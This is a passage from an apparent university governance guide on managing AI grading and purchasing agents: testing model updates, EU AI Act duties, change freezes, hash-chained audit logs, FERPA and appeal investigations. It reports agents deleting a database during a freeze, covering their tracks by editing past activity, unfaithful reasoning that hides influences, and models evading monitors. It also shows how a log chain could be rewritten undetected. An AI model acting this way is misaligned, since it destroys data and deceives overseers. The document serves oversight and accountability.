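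| Change from old model to new | Scripts | Students crossing the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 110 | 0 |
| 4 points lower | 50 | 9, from pass to fail |
| 1 point higher | 40 | 3, from fail to pass |

The average shift is small:

(50 × −4 + 40 × 1) ÷ 200 = −0.8 points

A department that looked only at the average would probably accept the new model. Nine students lose a pass and 3 gain one, so the number of passes falls by just 6, but 12 students (6% of the group) get a different result. If 30 of the 200 scripts had old marks within 5 points of the pass mark, the new model changed the result for 40% of these borderline students.

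The university should therefore write its acceptance rule before it runs the test:

```
ACCEPT the new model only if all of these hold:
  average shift                is 1 point or less, up or down
  scripts that move by more than 5 points   number 4 or fewer
  students who cross the pass mark          number 2 or fewer
OTHERWISE keep the old model and report the result
```

The new model meets the first two conditions and fails the third. If the department had written no rule, someone who wanted the update with exams three weeks away could have pointed to the average afterwards and called 12 crossings acceptable. They might have been right, but people are poor judges of what is acceptable once they know which answer is convenient. Under a rule that mentioned only the average, the model would have passed without any argument.

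The university should run the old model twice before choosing a limit of 2, because a language model can give the same script different marks on different days. If 8 students cross the pass mark between those runs, a limit of 2 would reject every possible replacement, and 12 crossings would be much weaker evidence against the new model. That much variation would also be a strong reason to stop using the old model.

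A crossing also doesn't show which model is wrong, so two examiners could mark the 12 scripts without seeing any earlier marks. If they agree with the new model on most of them, the university has learned that the old model made mistakes last year. It should then reconsider the rule openly before the next test instead of waiving it for this one.

The timing of a model change can affect whether grading is fair. An AI ethics white paper from California State University Channel Islands describes fair grading as involving similar standards for all students. If the agent has marked 120 of 200 scripts when the vendor switches to a model that marks slightly more harshly, the last 80 students are held to a stricter standard. The department should finish the group on the old model or mark all 200 again with the new one.

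An update can also make unchanged checks less reliable. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital where one program's risk score sets the alarm thresholds of another. After a routine update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, the second program may perform worse, because its makers tested it against the old scores. Rivera's check for essay marks that differ from the midterm by 20 points or more has the same weakness. If a new model gives fewer very high and very low marks, the check will flag fewer essays, even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

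### Poudyal's case for renewed academic approval

The tests so far measure how well an agent does an unchanged job. Biranchi Poudyal, who researches AI governance at Charles Darwin University in Australia, is more concerned with updates that change the job. In *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026), he imagines a university that approves a tool to help lecturers prepare feedback. A later update lets the tool propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software has already suggested the score and given the reasons for it.

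Poudyal argues that the original approval does not cover this. Feedback helps students learn, while grades represent achievement and often decide whether a student progresses, so each needs its own academic approval even if one system does both. He would require a review when an update does any of the following:

- moves a tool from giving feedback to grading;
- alters the tool's role in decisions about misconduct;
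- moves human intervention to a point after the assessment has first produced its results.

The academic official with authority over the assessment would decide whether the old approval is still valid. Technical and procurement staff would supply most of the evidence, and students could help identify harms that staff missed.

The first trigger is the most convincing, partly because universities' rules already depend on it. According to Poudyal, the University of Sydney permits approved AI for feedback but prohibits AI-driven marks in summative assessment. A permitted tool could therefore become prohibited without the lecturer changing anything.

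For the misconduct trigger, Poudyal cites a study of seven programs that claim to detect AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61.3% of language-test essays by non-native English writers. Poudyal accepts that this older study can't establish how current detectors perform. He argues that a university should test an altered detector on its own students' writing before the scores count against anyone, since even a new threshold changes who comes under suspicion.

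None of the three triggers clearly covers the hypothetical model replacement. The agent proposed marks both before and after the replacement, and the instructor reviewed them at the same stage, but 12 students crossed the pass mark. Poudyal's general principle is broader than his list because it includes any material change in a system's influence on assessment. A university could apply that principle by adding a fourth trigger that sends any update that fails the acceptance rule to the academic official.

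### What Articles 25 and 43(4) add

Poudyal borrows the structure of his argument from the EU AI Act. He argues that universities should apply similar logic in their own procedures, with criteria that can go beyond the law's, but he doesn't claim that the Act requires academic approval.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the vendor, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*). For education systems, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. The Digital Omnibus has amended Article 43, so a university should check the current wording before relying on these details.

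According to Schnurr, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined and documented those changes in advance.

Whether a vendor's model replacement counts as substantial therefore depends largely on what the vendor wrote at the start. Schnurr considers a similar case, in which a vendor swaps the model inside a recruitment system and its accuracy changes significantly. He concludes that the answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the update, and adds that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A vendor that plans for "periodic model replacement" in vague terms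 might avoid many reassessments, so the university should ask to see the plan and the limits it places on accuracy. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes his paper, though he takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

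Article 25 determines who carries the duties. In Poudyal's example, the vendor changes its own product by adding the grading function. If the university instead takes a tool that its maker intended only for feedback and instructs it to set grades, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's obligations. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original maker must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

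The maker does not owe any of that help if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A line in the vendor's terms such as "not for grading" could therefore leave a university with a provider's duties and little of the information it would need to meet them.

These rules are hard to apply to agents. Schnurr notes that Article 25 assumes somebody deliberately chooses a new purpose, while a general assistant with new tools might start doing a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should. If an instructor asks an assistant to "finish everything for this course" and it starts proposing grades, it is unclear who changed the purpose. Excluding grading from the agent's permissions is more reliable than trying to settle that question legally afterwards.

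### If vendors update too often

A university could find it unworkable to reapprove an agent after every change. If a vendor replaces its model four times a year and edits the agent's built-in instructions every two weeks, that one agent changes about 30 times a year. A committee that meets six times a year would have about five changes to review at each meeting, most of them already in use. McIntosh makes a similar complaint about university committees in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help* and wants them to receive regular information on AI developments.

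The objection defeats any rule that sends every update to a committee. It has much less force against Poudyal, whose triggers would leave out most of those 30 changes, though somebody still has to sort them. A university can agree the sorting in advance:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| New screen layout or faster servers, with no effect on marks | The vendor releases it and lists it afterwards |
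| New model or instructions for the same task | The university runs its acceptance test and goes ahead if the change passes |
| New tool or wider permissions | The agent's owner and the IT office assess and approve it |
| Any of Poudyal's triggers, or a failed acceptance test | The academic official decides before anyone uses it |

Only the last row needs academic judgement each time. For the second row, the academic official already made that judgement by setting the acceptance rule.

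Fixing the model version also reduces the number of changes. The university names the exact model its agent uses, and the vendor keeps that model until the university agrees to move. The instructions and content filters can still change unless the contract fixes them too. A fixed version can't last forever, because AI companies retire old models, and it may not last even a week. McIntosh describes how Anthropic released its Fable model on a Tuesday in June 2026 and took it offline by Friday, after the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to it. A university therefore needs a fallback it has already tested, which for grading can be the instructor.

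Neither approach works if the vendor doesn't announce its changes. Schnurr describes how providers commonly compare versions by sending randomly chosen users to the newer one. In an exam period, that could mean two instructors on the same course getting marks from different models without knowing it. A university could ask for contract terms under which the vendor:

- gives 60 days' notice of a new model, and makes no switch between the first exam and the posting of grades;
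- offers both models during the test, and keeps the old one for 30 days after the switch in case the university needs to go back;
- leaves the university's accounts out of such comparisons;
- reports the exact model version with each proposed mark;
- reports an emergency change within a day.

A small college may not have the bargaining power to get all of these. The last two should cost a vendor the least, and they still let the college find out that something has changed.

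### What HECVAT asks vendors

Many universities already send their suppliers the EDUCAUSE *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), a long questionnaire that covers security, privacy, accessibility and, since version 4, AI. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*, a guide from a company that sells risk-assessment software, reports that EDUCAUSE lists more than 250 institutions as users. UMass requires a completed HECVAT from every supplier of AI products.

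HECVAT Pro's *Change Management*, from an independent firm, lists the short titles of 16 change management questions in HECVAT 4.1.0. Several are useful for an agent, including those on documented change processes, upgrade scheduling, flexibility over upgrades, support for several versions at once and the authorisation of emergency changes. The question on notification concerns security changes, so it doesn't cover a change that makes the model mark more harshly. None of the 16 titles mentions replacing the AI model or retesting its output. HECVAT 4 puts its AI questions in a separate part, so a university should check those too before adding its own.

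A "yes" on the form may mean very little. An older, shorter version that Cursive Technology (2025) completed includes the question "Do you have a documented change management process?" The form calls for a summary, but the company, which sells education software, answered "Yes" and gave the title of its policies and procedures document. The document may be good, but the answer doesn't show whether a customer would hear about an update before it happened.

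Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) is more demanding. It warns vendors that they need to support a phrase like "the vendor handles testing" with a specific role, control or piece of evidence.

The answers also go out of date, because they describe the product as it was when the vendor filled in the form. The vendor in the earlier example would make about 30 changes over the following year. EDUCAUSE lets universities modify the questionnaire, so they can add questions about agents. A good question would be how many days' notice the vendor gave customers the last time it replaced the model, and what it tested, because the vendor can't answer by just naming a policy.

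### Freezes at grade deadlines and year-end

A university needs two freezes around a grade deadline, one on the agent and one on the official records. The agent's model, instructions and permissions are frozen from the first exam until the registrar posts the grades, so that they are the same for every student. The records are frozen once the submission deadline passes, and after that a grade can change only through the formal procedure.

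Finance offices do something similar when they close the books at the end of the financial year. Suppose the year ends on 30 June, the laboratory has $1,200 left that it will lose at midnight, and its agent submits the $900 glove order at 11:58 p.m. The approver accepts the order at 12:05 a.m. The finance system should use its own clock, because an agent that could set the date might write 30 June to complete its task. The system should treat the order as part of the new year and hold it for the lab manager.

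The Replit agent deleted a live database during a change freeze that existed only as an instruction. NIST's catalogue includes a control for enforcing a freeze automatically. Open Security Architecture lists it as "Automated Documentation, Notification, and Prohibition of Changes" and marks it as necessary only for high-rated systems. A gradebook or purchasing system may well have a lower rating, so a university would have to decide to add the control itself.

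To enforce a records freeze, an administrator can set the gateway to refuse all writes from a given minute and have the agent's write credentials expire at the same time. The gateway has to check the time of writing, not the time of approval, because approved requests may still be waiting in a queue when the freeze begins. If the deadline is 5 p.m. and Rivera approves a mark at 4:50 but its turn in the queue comes at 5:10, the gateway should refuse it. Someone should try one write in a dummy course just after the deadline to confirm that the gateway refuses it.

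Real errors turn up during freezes, and a vendor may need to fix a security flaw. NIST's control covers unscheduled changes, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, so the procedure should provide for exceptions. A named person could lift the freeze for an hour, for one record or one repair, giving a reason. The agent should be able to request an exception but not grant one.

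The university has no technical way to freeze a model that runs on a vendor's computers, but it can have the gateway compare the version the vendor reports with the approved version and stop accepting marks if they differ. The vendor might report no version, or report the same name for an altered model, so the agent can also mark the same ten old scripts every night. If those marks change by more than they usually do between runs, the agent's owner should suspend the agent and ask the vendor what has changed.

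## Audit logs

In June the registrar lowered student 4417's grade from a C to a C minus, because Rivera's agent had entered 87 for an essay she had marked 78. If the student appeals, they will probably ask who entered the 87, whether anyone checked it, and how the university can be sure 78 is right. The university can answer only from what its systems recorded in March, before anyone knew there would be a dispute.

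### How an audit log differs from other records

An audit log should be tamper-evident, which means that someone may still be able to alter it, but others can detect the change.

Programmers use a debugging log to find faults in software. It might show that request 5561 failed after nine seconds. Programmers can change the log's format or delete it after a week. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note that developers' tracking tools record technical details such as code versions but often omit who approved a change and why.

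A chat transcript is good evidence of what Rivera told the agent to do, but it gives only the agent's own account of what it did, and the Replit agent's account was wrong. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, adds that if a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript.

An audit log only records an agent's actions, but that record lets an investigator ask a question months later that nobody had thought to monitor for. Live monitoring, which checks actions as they happen and may stop one, doesn't necessarily keep a record.

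The gateway should write the audit log, and the agent should be unable to edit it. An August 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent had internet access and reduced safeguards. After a human reviewer challenged its work on a public code-sharing site, the agent edited its earlier activity there to make it look harmless. An investigator who relied on that site alone would have seen the edited version.

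### A complete entry for the disputed mark

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that each log entry record eight things: the action the agent requested, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the action that ran, what changed, the material the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The entry records the requested action separately from the one that ran because they can differ, for example if the gateway rounds a grade of 87.5 to 88 before sending it.

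For student 4417's essay, the gateway might have written this entry, which is again an illustration:

```
entry        31207
time         12 Mar 2026, 02:13:07, gateway clock
agent        agent-essay-marks-07
version      model 4.2 | instructions v6
acting for   M. Rivera, instructor of record
instruction  "Enter the Essay 1 marks from the cover sheets"
evidence     scan of cover sheet 4417 (digest 5b1e...) | read as 87
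action       write mark | student 4417 | Essay 1
old value    none
new value    87
rule         essay-1-marks v3 | first entry, 0 to 100 | allowed
approval     not required before writing | batch due for sampling
result       Canvas accepted it | read back as 87 | request e2b7...
previous     digest of entry 31206: 9c40...
```

Each field answers a question that the student might raise:

| The student's question | Field | Answer |
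|---|---|---|
| Who or what entered the 87? | Agent, version | Rivera's agent, with a known model and set of instructions |
| Who allowed it to? | Acting for, instruction | Rivera, who asked it to copy her marks |
| What was the mark based on? | Evidence | A cover sheet that reads 78 |
| Did it replace an earlier mark? | Action, old value, new value | No, it was the first mark for Essay 1 |
| Did it happen before the deadline? | Time | Yes, eight days before the agent's access ended |
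| Did the rules permit it? | Rule | Yes |
| Did a person check it? | Approval | Not before the agent entered it |
| Did the mark reach the gradebook? | Result | Yes, as 87 |
| Has anyone altered this entry since? | Previous | The digests can show this |

The evidence field settles the main question, because the student can look at the scan and see a 78. It also records how the agent read the scan. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, recommends that logs record this kind of link between evidence and the value an agent puts in a tool call. Without that link, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent misread the sheet or mistyped the value.

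A later check needs its own log entry. If Rivera sampled ten marks the next morning, the log should record which ten, so the student can learn that their mark was not checked. For approvals given in advance, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because anyone who can write to the log could enter Rivera's name.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines three possible results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or nobody can decide. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field that the relevant entries never record, nobody can decide whether the agent complied. For example, if a log has no approval field, it can't establish whether a person approved a mark, however many entries it contains.

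### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The last field in the entry is part of a hash chain. A digest, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from text, and changing the text changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it.

Real digests are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds 7 times the mark, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 00.

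| Entry | Mark | Digest of the entry before | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 00 | 09 |
| 2 | 64 | 09 | 75 |
| 3 | 71 | 75 | 22 |

For entry 2, the sum is 3 × 9 + 7 × 64 = 475, which gives 75.

Suppose someone wants to hide the agent's error and changes the 87 in entry 1 to 78. That entry's digest is now 46, because 7 × 78 = 546. But entry 2 still contains the old digest, 09, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

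Someone who controls the whole log can remove the mismatch by recalculating everything after the edit:

| Entry | Mark | Digest of the entry before | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 00 | 46 |
| 2 | 64 | 46 | 86 |
| 3 | 71 | 86 | 55 |

This chain is consistent, and the only trace of the edit is that the last digest is 55 instead of 22. To detect the edit, someone else needs to have kept the 22. The gateway could send its latest digest each night to the internal audit office, which would keep it on storage that the gateway's administrators can't change. The administrators could then make undetected changes only to entries logged since the last digest was sent.

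The toy rule has only 100 possible digests, so a forger could easily find a different mark that produces the same digest. SHA-256, a standard method, has about 10^77 possible digests and is computed over every field in the entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these defences on a simulated log of 10,000 events, attacking it at ten positions in each of several ways. With plain logging, they detected nothing. A hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry could expose the change. Grouping entries under a shared digest allowed them to detect those changes too. They detected a second, internally consistent version of the log only when they compared it with digests published outside the system, but that comparison worked every time. That perfect detection rate follows almost automatically from the mathematics,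 so the more useful result is which layer detects which attack.

Researchers published their log digests on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. A university rarely needs this. The researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they reserve the blockchain for organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party.

A hash chain cannot prove that the log is complete or accurate. If a browser agent changes a mark without going through the gateway, the log has no entry for that change. If the gateway records a false value in the first place, the chain will still verify.

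Keeping the log takes little time or storage. In the simulation, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Entries for all 200 essays would take about a hundredth of a second and 100 kilobytes. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a similar speed for another hash-chained recorder, about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when a system also checked each action before it ran, which would add up to less than two seconds for the whole class. The scans would take up 100 megabytes at half a megabyte each, about a thousand times as much as the entries.

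Existing agent systems seldom have this protection. Among the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### What Canvas and a student information system record

Canvas already logs grade changes. According to Instructure's *Grade Change Log*, each event contains the time, the grade before and after, whether the instructor excused the student from the work, whether the grading was anonymous, a version number, and a request number. It also links to the course, assignment, student and grader, and sometimes to a page view.

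This is a good record of what changed, but the event has no field for the agent, its developer key, its instructions, the evidence, the reason or any approval. The single grader field can name Rivera or her agent, but not both. The sample entry includes the request number because it may help an investigator find other records of the same request.

An instructor sees even less, only the seven columns listed in College for Creative Studies' *Gradebook History*: date, student, grader, artifact (the piece of work), before, after and current. Administrators can search by course, assignment, grader, student and date, according to Instructure's *How do I view grade change activity for an account*.

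The registrar's system has similar gaps. Oracle's *Auditing Grade Changes*, which covers the company's student records software, describes an audit table that records the user who changed the enrolment record, the student, and the record before and after the change. For student 4417, that user might be Rivera or the program that copied the roster. The table's fields don't connect the C to the essay mark that produced it, so the investigator has to trace the grade back from the SIS to Canvas and then to the gateway.

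A finance system needs its own test. For example, the purchasing agent could request one box of gloves, someone could change the quantity to two, and a budget holder could approve the order. The order's history should then identify the agent, the lab manager it acted for, the person who changed the quantity and the approver, and still show the original quantity. If the history omits any of this, the gateway has to record the missing details along with the finance system's order number.

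### Whether an agent's stated reasons are evidence

An agent that proposes marks can also record its reasons, such as a clear argument and weak use of sources for a 75. Those reasons may not show how the agent arrived at the mark, though staff might treat them as the explanation if the student appeals.

Researchers test a model's explanations by planting a hint in a question, for example that an expert favours answer C. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was someone's opinion, which a model might repeat to please them, the models mentioned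 it in 53.9% of cases.

Young also found, using a keyword count, that the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working notes but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement, though some answers may omit it because they are shorter. Either way, an instructor who reads only the agent's final explanation sees the less informative text.

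These were multiple-choice questions, and it is difficult to judge how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint it used. Young earlier scored the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites research from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. That is more reassuring for a long calculation than for an essay mark, which a model can produce without writing any reasoning first.

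Newer models aren't clearly becoming more open. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

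Experts disagree about whether to log an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to record it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

For grading, a university should at least keep any explanation the instructor saw when she approved a mark. The explanation is solid evidence of what she relied on, even if it doesn't reliably show why the agent proposed that mark. To investigate why, the university can use the researchers' method. Suppose an essay includes the sentence "My tutor thought this deserved a 75", and the agent's explanation doesn't mention it. The university can have the same version of the agent mark the essay ten times with the sentence and ten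 times without it. If the average is 75 with the sentence and 69 without it, the sentence probably influenced the mark. This works only if the log identifies the version and the university has kept the essay.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that propose marks, this duty and the Act's other high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027.

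Article 12 sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, so a vendor could comply without using the fields in the sample entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't require cryptographic tamper evidence either. The biometric list includes the identity of the people who verified the result, which is worth recording for grades too.

The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Record Keeping*, a guide to complying with the Act, explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, such as universities.

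Six months is too short for many grade disputes. The entry from 12 March could disappear on 12 September, so a student who found an error in October would be too late to consult it. If a university lets students appeal for a year after it posts a grade, it should keep the entries for at least that year and until it has decided any open appeal. These rules do not cover the purchasing agent, and they probably do not cover an agent that only copies marks, so the university has to set its own retention period for both.

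### Students' rights under FERPA

FERPA doesn't require a university to log every grade change, but it gives students rights over the records that exist. The regulations, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA*, define education records as those directly related to a student and maintained by the university or a party acting for it. A log entry with a student's number and grade almost certainly fits this definition, even if a vendor stores it.

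The university must let student 4417 inspect their records within 45 days of a request and respond to reasonable requests for an explanation. It can't destroy the records while the request is outstanding, so someone has to be able to suspend automatic deletion. If a record covers several students, each may see only the part about them. A log entry for 25 marks would need editing before a student could inspect it, which is a good reason for the gateway to write one entry per mark.

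Students can also ask the university to amend a record they believe is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of their privacy. If the university refuses, it must offer a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome, who must decide solely on the evidence presented. A student who loses can place a statement in the record. People generally understand this right to cover a mark that someone recorded wrongly, such as 87 instead of 78, but not a disagreement with the instructor's judgement. A student who thinks an essay deserved a higher mark needs to use the university's ordinary appeal procedure.

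FERPA requires a university to log each disclosure of a student's personal information, recording who requested or received it and their legitimate interest in it. Disclosures to school officials are exempt. A vendor can count as a school official if it does work that employees would otherwise do, is under the university's direct control in its use of the records, and follows the limits on passing them on. An approved grading agent may therefore need no disclosure record. It would be hard to argue that the university directly controls a browser agent that an instructor installed on her own.

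If such an agent accidentally sent marks to an outside company, the university would have to respond to the disclosure, not just record it. *Documenting FERPA Disclosures* (2026), a guide for George Washington University staff, requires them to report accidental disclosures to the privacy office and explain what was disclosed, who received it, how it happened and what they did to limit the harm.

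### How to keep less personal data

A detailed log is also a large new collection of student data. If every entry contained a copy of the essay, the cover sheet and the agent's conversation, someone who broke into the log could read all of it. The GDPR requires European universities to keep only the personal data they need.

The most practical compromise is to keep log entries separate from the content they refer to. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends filling entries mostly with identifiers, labels and digests, and storing the full content elsewhere. The sample entry records a reference to the scan and the scan's digest. An investigator with permission can open the scan and check that it still matches the digest in the log. People who maintain the log don't need to see the scan.

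A digest alone doesn't hide a mark. There are only 101 whole marks from 0 to 100, so anyone who knows the rest of an entry could calculate the digest for each mark and see which matches. The program should add a long random number to the content before calculating the digest, and store that number with the content.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content with a separate key for each event. If an appeal concerns one essay, the university can give the investigator only that essay's key. It could later destroy keys to make the content unreadable while leaving the chain intact. But one master key for each group of events can regenerate the individual keys, so the content could still be recovered if the university deleted only student 4417's key. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR's right to erasure. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining entries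 reveal.

It also helps to set different retention periods for different records. A university might delete the agent's conversations after one term, keep the scans until the appeal deadline, and keep the short entries for longer. The university should also record who reads the log, since a staff member who searches it for one student is looking at that student's records.

### Alerts and reconciliation

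Before the agent starts, a university needs to decide who will read the agent's logs and how often. Otherwise, it could repeat OpenAI's mistake of keeping records without searching them.

Some conditions should trigger an immediate alert: a write during a freeze, a refused request followed by another attempt on the same record, or a chain that no longer matches its stored digest. The gateway can check for these with ordinary code if the log has structured fields. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log from a simulated incident for one safety check, they got 79 matches, of which only one was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry.

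Reconciliation is a periodic comparison of records that ought to agree. Each comparison finds different errors:

| Records compared | What the comparison can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| LMS totals and SIS grades | A grade that someone copied wrongly or changed without approval | The 87, because both systems show a C |
| Canvas's grade changes and the gateway's log | A write that bypassed the gateway, or an entry someone deleted | The 87, because both show the same mark |
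| The gateway's log and the cover sheets | The 87 | A mark that Rivera wrote on the wrong sheet |
| The agent's purchase requests, orders and invoices | A duplicate or altered order | An unnecessary order that everyone approved |

A hash chain can't prove that the gateway's log is complete, but comparing the log with Canvas's records partly makes up for this. If the agent's account made 201 changes in Canvas and the gateway logged 200, someone has to explain the unlogged change.

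For grades, the best time to compare the LMS with the SIS is after the instructor submits the roster and before the registrar posts it. Suppose 195 of 200 grades match. Of the five that differ, three have an approved reason, such as an extension, and the instructor deliberately overrode a fourth, so somebody needs to look into only the fifth.

For purchases, suppose the gateway's log shows 60 orders in a month, worth $18,400, while the finance system has 61, worth $19,300. The extra $900 is a second order of gloves. The finance system had accepted the first, but its reply never reached the gateway, which sent the order again without logging the retry. Both orders have a receipt and an invoice, so the three-way match passed twice. If the gateway gives each request a unique number and the finance system refuses repeats, a retry can't create a second order.

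### The steps of an investigation

The person who investigates student 4417's appeal should be neither Rivera nor the administrator who runs the gateway. The investigation could run as follows:

1. Preserve the evidence. The investigator suspends automatic deletion for everything connected with Essay 1 and, if the agent is still active, has its write access suspended.
2. Verify the log. A program recalculates the chain and compares it with the digest that the audit office received after the entry of 12 March.
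3. Establish what happened. The investigator matches Canvas's event with the gateway's entry by the request number. The OpenClaw study recommends completing this factual record before trying to explain it.
4. Check the rules. Rule v3 allowed the entry, and nobody had to approve it beforehand, so the investigator should ask who decided that checking a sample was enough.
5. Find the cause. If the same version of the agent reads the same scan ten times and sees 87 in four of them, Rivera's handwriting is a likely explanation.
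6. Look for other errors. Someone compares the remaining 199 cover sheets with the marks. Any student with a wrong posted grade needs a formal grade change, even if they never complained.
7. Explain the result. The student receives the entry, the image of the sheet that reads 78, and instructions for taking the appeal further.

A university can rehearse this before a real dispute. The commentary on Mondaq suggests choosing one important task and testing whether the records alone show the agent's instructions, model, credentials, outside contacts and required approvals. It also suggests checking which of those records would still exist 90 days later. For the mark the agent entered on 12 March, the 90 days end on 10 June, the day after the registrar posted the correction.
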